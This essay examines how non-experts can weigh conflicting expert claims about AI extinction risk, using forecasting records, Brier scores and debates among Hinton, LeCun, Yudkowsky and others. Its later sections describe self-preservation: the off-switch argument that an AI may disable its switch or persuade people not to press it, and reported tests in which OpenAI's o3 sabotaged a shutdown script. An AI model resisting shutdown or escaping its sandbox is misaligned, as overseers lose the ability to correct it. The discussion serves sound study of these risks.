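In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that ordinary people with access to the internet can judge scientific testimony quite well. In her view, they should first work out which experts are trustworthy, partly from the experts' honesty and response to criticism, and then find out whether those experts agree. They should accept a consensus if there is one and otherwise suspend judgement.

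Anderson's main example was climate change, where this advice gives a clear answer. On AI risk, following it means a novice would adopt neither Hinton's estimate nor LeCun's. This is sensible advice about belief, and it would keep many people from repeating a percentage because they liked the person who gave it.

A minister may not need to know the exact risk to judge a policy, which is one reply to the usual objection that policy can't wait. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The measure would prevent 1 unit of expected harm if the risk is 1%, and 20 units if the risk is 20%.

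A measure that costs less than 1 unit is then worth adopting whoever is right, and one that costs more than 20 isn't worth adopting on either estimate. Researchers' disagreement matters for the measures in between. This reasoning has limits, since someone who thinks the risk is zero will see no benefit in even the cheapest measure, and someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad will accept almost any cost.

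The survey answers fit this pattern fairly well. In the latest round, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety, which costs little compared with the money going into AI. They split almost evenly on the pace of development, where a mistake in either direction could do great harm. Support for safety research has also grown. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that 68% wanted to give it a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Researchers tend to recommend more research, which makes this agreement less impressive, but it comes from people who disagree about much else.

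Waiting for consensus also rewards anyone who can create the appearance of dispute. Tobacco companies did this for decades by paying for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer seem unsettled. A few unworried scientists funded by industry could block action on AI in the same way, and a few alarmed ones funded by philanthropists could keep a danger on the agenda after most of their colleagues had stopped believing in it. Anderson proposes counting only trustworthy experts, so a novice has to judge individuals first.

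### Two official panels

Governments have tried to give the public something better than a survey by asking experts to review the evidence together. For Bengio's International AI Safety Report, he and his colleagues choose the writers, while more than 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate members of an advisory panel. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Bengio's former institute, Mila, make up the secretariat.

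According to its disclaimer, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Readers therefore can't assume that all of its hundred or so contributors agree with every sentence. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major" about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them, without saying how many of them were on each side.

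The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objections. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These rules make it harder for one laboratory or country to dominate, and they should bring in people who didn't all train together. They don't ensure a mix of opinions about extinction, because a panel with 40 nationalities could still have no members who share LeCun's view, or none who share Yudkowsky's.

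The Assembly asked the panel for an annual summary report that was relevant to policy but didn't prescribe it. Forty people who have to produce a single text can be tempted to leave out whatever they can't agree on, and on AI risk that includes the questions the public most wants answered. Bengio's report is less constrained because its contributors don't have to endorse it, but critics can more easily dismiss it as its chairman's work. Either body would help novices more if it published how many members accepted each main finding and let the others explain why they didn't.

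## What past predictions reveal about researchers

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of his five kinds of evidence available to a novice. He argues that a novice who can't judge claims inside a field can still check some of an expert's past claims, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and obvious at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself people there will be able to check by looking up. If an astronomer keeps making such predictions and keeps being right, a novice can infer that she has some special way of knowing, without learning any astronomy. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work.

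Goldman is most impressed by a correct answer when the expert had to pick it from a huge number of possibilities, as engineers did when they worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon, because a correct yes or no may be luck. He also concedes that novices can seldom get the records they need. A juror can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right. Someone wondering about Hinton can at least search for what he said in 2016, but they will mostly find predictions that somebody had a reason to remember.

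### How to score a forecaster

A usable prediction has a date, a deadline and a probability. The date proves that the speaker made it beforehand. Without a deadline, a prediction such as "AI will do this eventually" can never be proved wrong. Without a probability, a speaker who said that something "could" happen can claim afterwards to have meant 5% or 80%. A fair record also includes every prediction the person made, whereas Jensen Huang's favourite evidence against Hinton is one forecast from a career of more than fifty years.

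The usual way to mark such a record is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who was certain and wrong every time would get 1.

Suppose a speaker makes ten claims with 90% confidence in each and is right about six. Each correct claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.3, so the average is 0.33.

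| Probability given each time | Claims that came true | Added by each correct claim | Added by each wrong claim | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | any number | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first two speakers were right equally often, but the one who said 90% scored worse than a person who said 50% to everything. Forecasters also can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If someone believes the chance of an event is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

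Scores are comparable only if people answered similar questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes a similar complaint about a public contest between AI systems and human forecasters. Only a fraction of the contest's questions have been settled, and those tend to have the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to find fault, but the point is sound.

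Luck affects short prediction records more than most people expect. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 38% chance of getting at least six right. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) modelled contests between forecasters of differing ability and found that even 100 questions were not enough to reliably show the differences, because some biased contestants win when events happen to match their bias. Gross overconfidence is easier to detect. If a speaker's 90% claims came true 90% of the time, independently of each other, the chance of six or fewer out of ten coming true would be only about 1%. Ten predictions can therefore be enough to expose a bad forecaster, but identifying the best one takes many more. Nobody seems to have collected close to a hundred dated probabilities from Hinton or LeCun.

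### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of this kind, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. He recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. From the 1980s until 2003, he asked them for probabilities on questions about the future of particular countries, some inside their specialism and some outside it. They typically had to divide their probability among three outcomes: something would stay the same, increase or decrease. He collected more than 80,000 estimates.

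On average, the experts' forecasts were no more accurate than giving all three outcomes the same probability, and they were less accurate than simple rules such as extending the current trend. The experts were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

Some experts predicted better than others, and the difference had more to do with how they thought than with their politics or qualifications. Tetlock used a questionnaire to sort them into foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing, a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained everything with one theory and were very sure of it. Foxes were more accurate. They took ideas from many sources, doubted themselves and changed their minds. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their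 own field, where they knew enough to build a convincing story.

Among the political commentators Tetlock studied, those the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock thought broadcasters liked "hedgehogs", experts with one big idea, because they are easy to follow. Since the finding is a tendency in a different field, it gives a novice only a mild reason for caution about any celebrated forecaster, LeCun as much as Hinton. Time concludes from this research that journalists should hold experts to account for their forecasts.

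Yudkowsky and LeCun both look like hedgehogs, since Yudkowsky reasons mainly from an idea about the goals of trained systems and LeCun from one about the limits of learning from text. But Tetlock classified experts using questionnaires, while a novice has only a few interviews, in which the speakers were probably trying to be clear and may have seemed more like hedgehogs than they are. Hedgehogs also correctly predicted some upheavals that nearly everyone else missed. If AI is going to cause an upheaval, a hedgehog may well be the one who predicted it, but several others will have predicted different upheavals with equal confidence.

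Tetlock also recorded what experts said after being wrong. Few changed their minds much, and many said they had nearly been right or that only their timing was off.

### Hinton on radiologists, videos and jokes

The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) quotes Hinton as saying at a 2016 conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The New Republic includes a hedge that many accounts leave out, which gave him a longer deadline that passed in 2026: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

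*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had ten years ago, but still has too few. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, went from around 260 radiologists to more than 400 while adopting over 250 AI models in its radiology department.

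The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience in 2016 and found Hinton's argument compelling. Bengio was on stage, and nobody there objected. Gans now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training people, which depended on much outside it. Reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, a rule Hinton could not have inferred from his knowledge of neural networks. Even the narrower prediction came only partly true. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work.

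Gans and his coauthors had looked into what radiologists do, and they did better in their book on AI, which listed five jobs that people would still have to do with medical images.

According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Many forecasters admit less, but Tetlock's experts also often excused their predictions by saying that only the timing was wrong. The timing mattered in Hinton's case because he had given a deadline, along with advice that people could act on. A doctor writing in the *New Republic* knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

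Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is false. Hinton has worked on neural networks since 1972, and "for a long time, they didn't work very well", he says in an interview for the University of Edinburgh. Most researchers rejected the approach at the time, but it now underlies nearly all modern AI. Hinton was right that it would work, although he set no deadline and it took about forty years.

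Hinton's smaller predictions have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2014 he said he would be disappointed if nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about it within five years, according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). By 2019 research systems could do little more than caption short clips, though AI models can now do what he described. While he worked at Google, he thought that getting jokes might take AI a long time, according to the headline of the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*. In 2022 a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny, which he has since listed among the things that alarmed him. His dates have been off by years, which matters because he now expects catastrophe in perhaps ten years or fewer.

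### LeCun and Marcus on what language models can't do

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explained this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Anyone could check this example, and it went against him. ChatGPT came out ten months later, and it and its successors could answer questions like this one. LeCun can reply that a correct answer about a table isn't the same as understanding tables, and that many later models have also learned from pictures.

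LeCun has since made the general argument in a form that is harder to test. In March 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text used to train a language model, even though a person would need 170,000 years to read that text (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In the same conversation he asked why AI systems that pass exams can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or to clear a dinner table (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). These were fair observations about 2024, but they don't establish what would prove him wrong, or when.

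At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun said that within five years nobody in their right mind would still use the present kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. He gave no probability, but the January 2030 deadline makes the prediction easier to check. So far, the leading systems are still built around language models.

LeCun also made one of the best predictions about how modern AI would work. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake: learning from unlabelled data was most of the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and learning from rewards was the cherry. Years later, the language models behind popular chatbots got most of their knowledge by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Companies have lately put much more effort into learning from rewards, but LeCun was right about where most of the knowledge would come from. Oddly, he now regards language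 models, the most successful example of this approach, as a dead end.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised language models for longer than LeCun has. He published lists of simple questions that early models got wrong. Scott Alexander put the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3, and added similar ones in case OpenAI had patched the originals by hand. He argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that some of the specific examples "have been remedied, but the general problems have not", and called his own record remarkably good.

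That reply is hard to score. If solving the examples doesn't count against the general claim, Marcus needs to say what would. Alexander made a related point on Astral Codex Ten, asking why models that improve with each generation should stop improving before they get everything right. Marcus's best-known headline, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", appeared in March 2022, shortly before the fastest progress the field had seen. He would say the wall was reliability, and models do still invent facts.

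His dated predictions are better than the headline. In December 2022 he forecast that GPT-4, which came out three months later, would still make foolish errors and couldn't be relied on for the truth. For 2024 he predicted several models about as good as GPT-4, a price war, no solution to models making up facts, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Most of that happened, and GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025. He has also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI will not be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The bet has a deadline, a stake and judges, so it is about as close to a scorable forecast as public argument gets.

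In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus accuses LeCun of once dismissing his criticisms of language models as a rearguard battle and then adopting them without credit. Marcus is hardly neutral, but if he is right, a novice would learn more from hearing what changed LeCun's mind than from hearing his conclusion again.

### Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo on the speed of AI

Yudkowsky's earliest predictions were wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the world would arrive "no later than 2010". Soon afterwards, the institute he had cofounded said it expected to build a superhuman AI itself, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small team with the right insight might produce an AI that rapidly improved itself. Progress since then has come mainly from large companies using enormous amounts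 of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's side of the argument. It could still accelerate suddenly if AI takes over AI research.

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected several of Yudkowsky's past predictions and argued that people should defer to him less. Critics replied that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky in middle age by opinions he held when very young, and was leaving out his successes. Both complaints have some merit, and Yudkowsky had disowned much of his early thinking by 2008. But in 2023 he told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected the technique behind it to get, an admission that bears directly on the subject he is best known for.

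In early 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expected AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, each gave a probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were poor, but Yudkowsky's was better, with a squared error of 0.71 (using 16%) against Christiano's 0.85. This is only one question about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and it doesn't test Yudkowsky's belief that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

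Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and signed the 2024 whistleblowers' letter by name, has a more detailed record. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story. He foresaw popular chatbots, a rush of investment, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports, all more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected AI to reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a program from Meta was already playing at a strong human level in November 2022. He also thought AI propaganda and censorship would by now have split the internet into separate ideological territories, which greatly exaggerates what has happened.

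In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four coauthors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. They graded their predictions for 2025 early in 2026. They found that progress on the quantities they could measure had been about 65% as fast as they had forecast. Most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. Kokotajlo had already said in November 2025 that things were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

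The authors graded their own predictions, though they published the misses. A forecast made in April about December of the same year is not a hard test, and the scenario's alarming events don't begin until 2027. Getting 2025 roughly right makes the next step a little more believable, but the ending depends on what goals very capable systems would have, and nothing that happened in 2025 could settle that.

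### What happened in the tournaments

Stories about individuals can be cherry-picked. In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions and the organisers score every answer. American intelligence agencies sponsored one from 2011 to 2015 in which some forecasters kept beating everyone else over hundreds of questions. Tetlock, whose team won, called them superforecasters.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they had assigned to the actual results on three AI tests and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

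| Result that AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, so their errors on AI don't mean that they underestimate every technology. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in each group failed to beat the results of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a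 reason to listen to a group of forecasters over any one prominent forecaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same underestimation in its newer panel. In late 2025 it asked experts how well the best AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute wrote up the survey. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

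A reader's comment under that article makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total. Even so, the experts were off by about five years. Developers also work hard to raise scores on well-known tests, so a forecaster could be more wrong about a score than about what AI can do in an office.

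These results count against anyone who was confident that AI would improve slowly, and the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may rest partly on that mistake. Correcting it wouldn't necessarily bring their estimates close to Hinton's. If a forecaster reached 0.4% by starting from a 20% chance that companies will build AI more capable than people, raising that chance to 50% and keeping the other steps the same would raise the estimate only to 1%.

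### Why the record runs out before extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately its participants answered short-range questions and how worried they were about extinction. The scores therefore give a novice little help in deciding whose view of extinction to follow. The correlation could be missing because skill at short-range questions doesn't carry over to long-range ones, or because 38 questions are too few to tell who has the skill.

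Waiting won't provide much evidence either, because humanity's survival to 2036 would barely count against Hinton's 10%. Survival has a 99% chance if the true risk is 1% and a 90% chance if it is 10%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is only 1.1. After ten years, a listener who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible would raise their probability that the 1% figure is right from 50% to about 52%.

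*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends scoring people on their predictions of milestones six to 24 months away. It treats extending these methods to distant questions as an unsolved problem.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how participants in the 2022 tournament behaved when the accuracy of their forecasts could not be checked for a long time. Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely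 to embarrass them. Part of the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, because someone who thinks the danger begins with superhuman AI has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the years before it arrives.

The camps also agree too much about the near future for events to show which is right. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and others at 0.12%. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The answers to even the best questions they found would probably have closed only a small part of the gap. The attack on Hugging Face did not resolve any of the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun, but it might have helped if both had said in 2025 how likely they thought such an attack was.

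### Whether governments should use these numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a July 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The remaining option is personal judgement, and they think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a guess, even one expressed as a precise number.

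They add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone's estimates of very rare events are reliable. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, barely penalizes errors in such estimates. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% overstates the risk tenfold, but this worsens his score on that question by only about 0.00008 on average. He could make the same error repeatedly and still rank near the top of forecasting tournaments.

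Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities for one-off events. Every election and war is unique in some respect, yet some people forecast them better than chance, so a probability isn't necessarily meaningless just because there is no record of similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that elections happen often enough to show who forecasts them well. That seems right, and it is why a superforecaster's 60% estimate for an election result deserves more trust than anyone's 10% estimate for human extinction.

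A stronger reply is that the objection also counts against low estimates, including Huang's zero. A minister who allows the next training run is treating the risk as small enough to accept, even if he never writes down a figure. If he does write one down, other people can at least ask how he got it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer measures that make sense under a wide range of risk estimates, such as better defences against hacking and biological attack. A ban on training more powerful systems is different because it could have enormous downsides, and its main benefit depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can check. Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast and Hinton's mistake about radiologists are both evidence about their judgement, but neither would help a minister much in deciding whether to support the ban.

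## What outsiders can learn from how researchers argue

A minister who can't check forecasts of human extinction can still watch the forecasters argue. Goldman lists experts' arguments first among the kinds of evidence novices can use, and novices can learn from them in two ways.

A listener who has good reason to believe an argument's premises, and sees that they strongly support the conclusion, has good reason to believe the conclusion too, whoever is speaking. Goldman calls this direct argumentative justification. Novices can rarely reach a conclusion this way when experts disagree, but they can check some of the premises, the ones Goldman calls exoteric. For example, anyone can confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but only a specialist can judge whether a better sandbox would contain a more capable system.

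In indirect justification, the listener judges how the speakers argue. Suppose one researcher answers every objection her opponent raises, and he never answers hers. A novice can't tell whether her answers are correct, but can notice that he gives none. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and says it means more than skill at debating. The novice infers that she probably knows more about the question, because that best explains how she argued, and that she is therefore more likely to be right. Either inference can fail, so Goldman treats her performance as a clue rather than proof.

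Goldman is wary of judging experts by their speed and polish. A quick, smooth answer may mean that a speaker has met the objection before, but a well-coached witness gives the same impression. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot to improve it, as they do in adversarial courts. Companies also pay for such coaching when they train their executives for television.

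### Signs of honesty and responsiveness

Anderson tells novices to find trustworthy experts before looking for a consensus. She wants them to assess whether speakers have expertise, are honest, and respond to evidence and arguments against their beliefs. She calls people dogmatic if they keep making a claim while ignoring objections from others with relevant expertise, and arrogant if they also expect the public to take their word for it.

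Apart from conflicts of interest and outright fraud, her signs of dishonesty include:

- repeatedly citing research that does not support the claim;
- picking out favourable data or quoting people out of context;
- persistently misrepresenting opponents' arguments;
- falsely accusing opponents of dishonesty.

Her best test of responsiveness is whether someone keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation. She imagines a man who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind legs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The man replies that there are no transitional fossils. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong but would have answered the palaeontologist.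 A listener who knows nothing about whales can still tell whether he has answered.

This test works only if the two sides have engaged with each other, since people can't be blamed for not answering an objection they never heard. Anderson is also suspicious of people who avoid peer review or take their ideas to the press before other experts have seen them. That would count against nearly everyone in the AI risk debate. Yudkowsky has made his case mostly online and in a book, AI companies publish their own safety reports, and LeCun argues on social media. Peer review matters more for experiments, which other researchers can't repeat if the methods are secret, than for arguments, which people can answer wherever they appear.

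Two more signs are not on Anderson's list but follow from the same idea. The first is that a researcher answers the strongest objection rather than the weakest. When Aidan Gomez of Cohere complained about fearmongering in 2023, he attacked the idea that language models would get access to nuclear weapons, which nobody else quoted in the TRT World report had claimed. The second is that a researcher says what evidence would change their mind. If they can't name any, a listener can't tell whether the belief depends on evidence.

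Croce and Marsili (2025), in *Misplaced Trust in Expertise*, propose that a reliable expert has reasons that are adequate by the standards of the field and states each claim with a confidence that matches those reasons. A reliable expert can still be wrong. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars, which turned out to be an illusion. He was reliable because his report was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell, who later insisted that intelligent Martians had dug irrigation ditches there, was unreliable. Someone who backs a claim with retracted papers is also unreliable, even if the claim is true.

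The second mark is easier for a novice to use on AI risk, because the first depends on a field having settled standards of evidence, and AI risk draws on several fields with different standards. A novice can at least ask whether a speaker hedges the uncertain parts of an argument more than the established parts. Croce and Marsili worry most about "rogue experts", who are competent in a field but systematically overstate their case on some question within it. Rogue experts have real credentials, so credentials don't help to detect them. Disagreeing with colleagues doesn't make someone a rogue expert, so neither Hinton nor LeCun is one merely because the other thinks he is wrong.

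### The argument about the off switch

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as speakers in favour. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against. The Hub published interviews that the host had recorded with each speaker beforehand, but such interviews can only show what speakers think, not how they respond to an opponent.

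One of the main disputes between the two sides was whether people could keep control of very capable AI. LeCun and Bengio had already taken part in a written exchange about this in autumn 2019, on Facebook, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article called "Don't Fear the Terminator". Stuart Russell objected, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee, and Bengio asked LeCun what he made of the objection. The argument runs roughly as follows:

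1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals.
2. A system can't achieve its goal while it is switched off.
3. A capable enough system will work this out, so it will have a reason to stop people switching it off unless something else in its goals outweighs that reason.
4. Developers don't yet know how to make sure that something does.
5. A very capable system might succeed in stopping them.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.99. If it disables the switch first, its expected value is 1. It will therefore disable the switch unless the penalty for doing so is more than 0.01.

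LeCun and Zador had argued that the drive to survive and dominate is a product of evolution and doesn't come with intelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the robot in the example has no such drive and its only goal is to deliver coffee. Tegmark makes a similar point about hostility when he says that people drove the West African black rhinoceros to extinction without hating rhinos.

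LeCun gave Russell a better answer when he pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once the coffee arrives. That argument works for a robot with a single errand, but not for a system with an open-ended job, such as running a company's computers.

He also said that developers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add more. In the coffee example, a penalty of more than 0.01 for touching the switch would indeed be enough to keep the robot from touching it. But the fourth premise is about whether developers know how to build safeguards that work, not whether they want them. The penalty would not stop the robot from talking its owner out of pressing the switch. Hinton made this point at a conference in May 2023, saying that if AI systems can't pull levers themselves,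 "they can certainly get us to pull levers". The robot would also have a reason to stop people from adding new safeguards, since a robot with different goals might not fetch the coffee.

LeCun has since proposed building AI around fixed objectives that include guardrails. This addresses the fourth premise, but as a plan for systems that nobody has built yet. He also replied in 2019 that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would beat it if both had similar computing power. This answers the fifth premise, provided that people can control the second machine.

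Melanie Mitchell argued in a 2019 newspaper essay that a machine with superhuman intelligence would hardly lack the common sense to see what people wanted. This answers the concern that an AI could misunderstand its instructions, but not the concern that it could understand them and still pursue some other goal it acquired in training. Her point has become stronger since then, because language models learn from human writing and usually interpret requests as people intend.

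LeCun did well by Anderson's test in this exchange, because he answered the objection rather than just repeating his first claim. Only his replies about the fourth premise fell short. However, the argument shows at most that an AI could resist being switched off. Even if nobody knows how to prevent that today, developers may learn before it matters. A speaker who goes from saying that disaster "might" happen to giving it a high probability needs further reasons.

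Researchers can now test part of the third premise. In 2025 Palisade Research told AI models to allow themselves to be shut down while they worked through a set of problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and found that the sabotage stopped when they made this clear. Palisade then tested more models and wordings, and reported that the wording made a large difference but that several models still sometimes interfered. A novice can follow this exchange fairly well, because each side answered the other with a new experiment.

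### What the Toronto vote measured

The organisers polled the audience before and after the debate. At the start, 67% agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the resolution, gained 4% of the vote, according to the blog Global Nerdy, which implies a final split of about 63% to 37%. They won because the rules rewarded the side that gained votes, although most of the audience apparently still agreed with the resolution.

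The result is weak evidence even about who argued better. LeCun and Mitchell had twice as many people to win over as their opponents. If 12% of each side had changed their votes for reasons unrelated to the arguments, about eight people in every hundred would have left the majority and four would have joined it, which alone would give LeCun and Mitchell a gain of 4 percentage points. The audience had also bought tickets for a debate about AI and was not a sample of the public.

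The wording was also vague. "Poses an existential threat" has no date or probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 60% could both vote yes. Someone who thought the danger was real but that engineers would deal with it in time could reasonably vote either way. A later event at Harvard did better by asking its audience for a probability before and after.

### An argument that lasted eight weeks

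The Forecasting Research Institute ran a better exchange, which *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, they read each other's arguments, talked to one another and revised their forecasts, without having to win over an audience. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project.

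The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best test questions was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. LeCun and Bengio were arguing about something close to this, but the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one.

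Longer-term expectations, such as how quickly AI would develop after 2030 and how well society would respond, explained more of the disagreement, and so did general outlook. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a claim about extinction needs very strong evidence. The worried participants started from the idea that a more capable species tends to displace a less capable one. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried participants and 30% for the sceptics.

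Anderson asks people to respond to objections, not to surrender to them, and these participants did respond. A novice who saw only that neither side gave way might still call both dogmatic. The two sides disagreed mostly about their starting assumptions, which an argument about AI can't easily settle.

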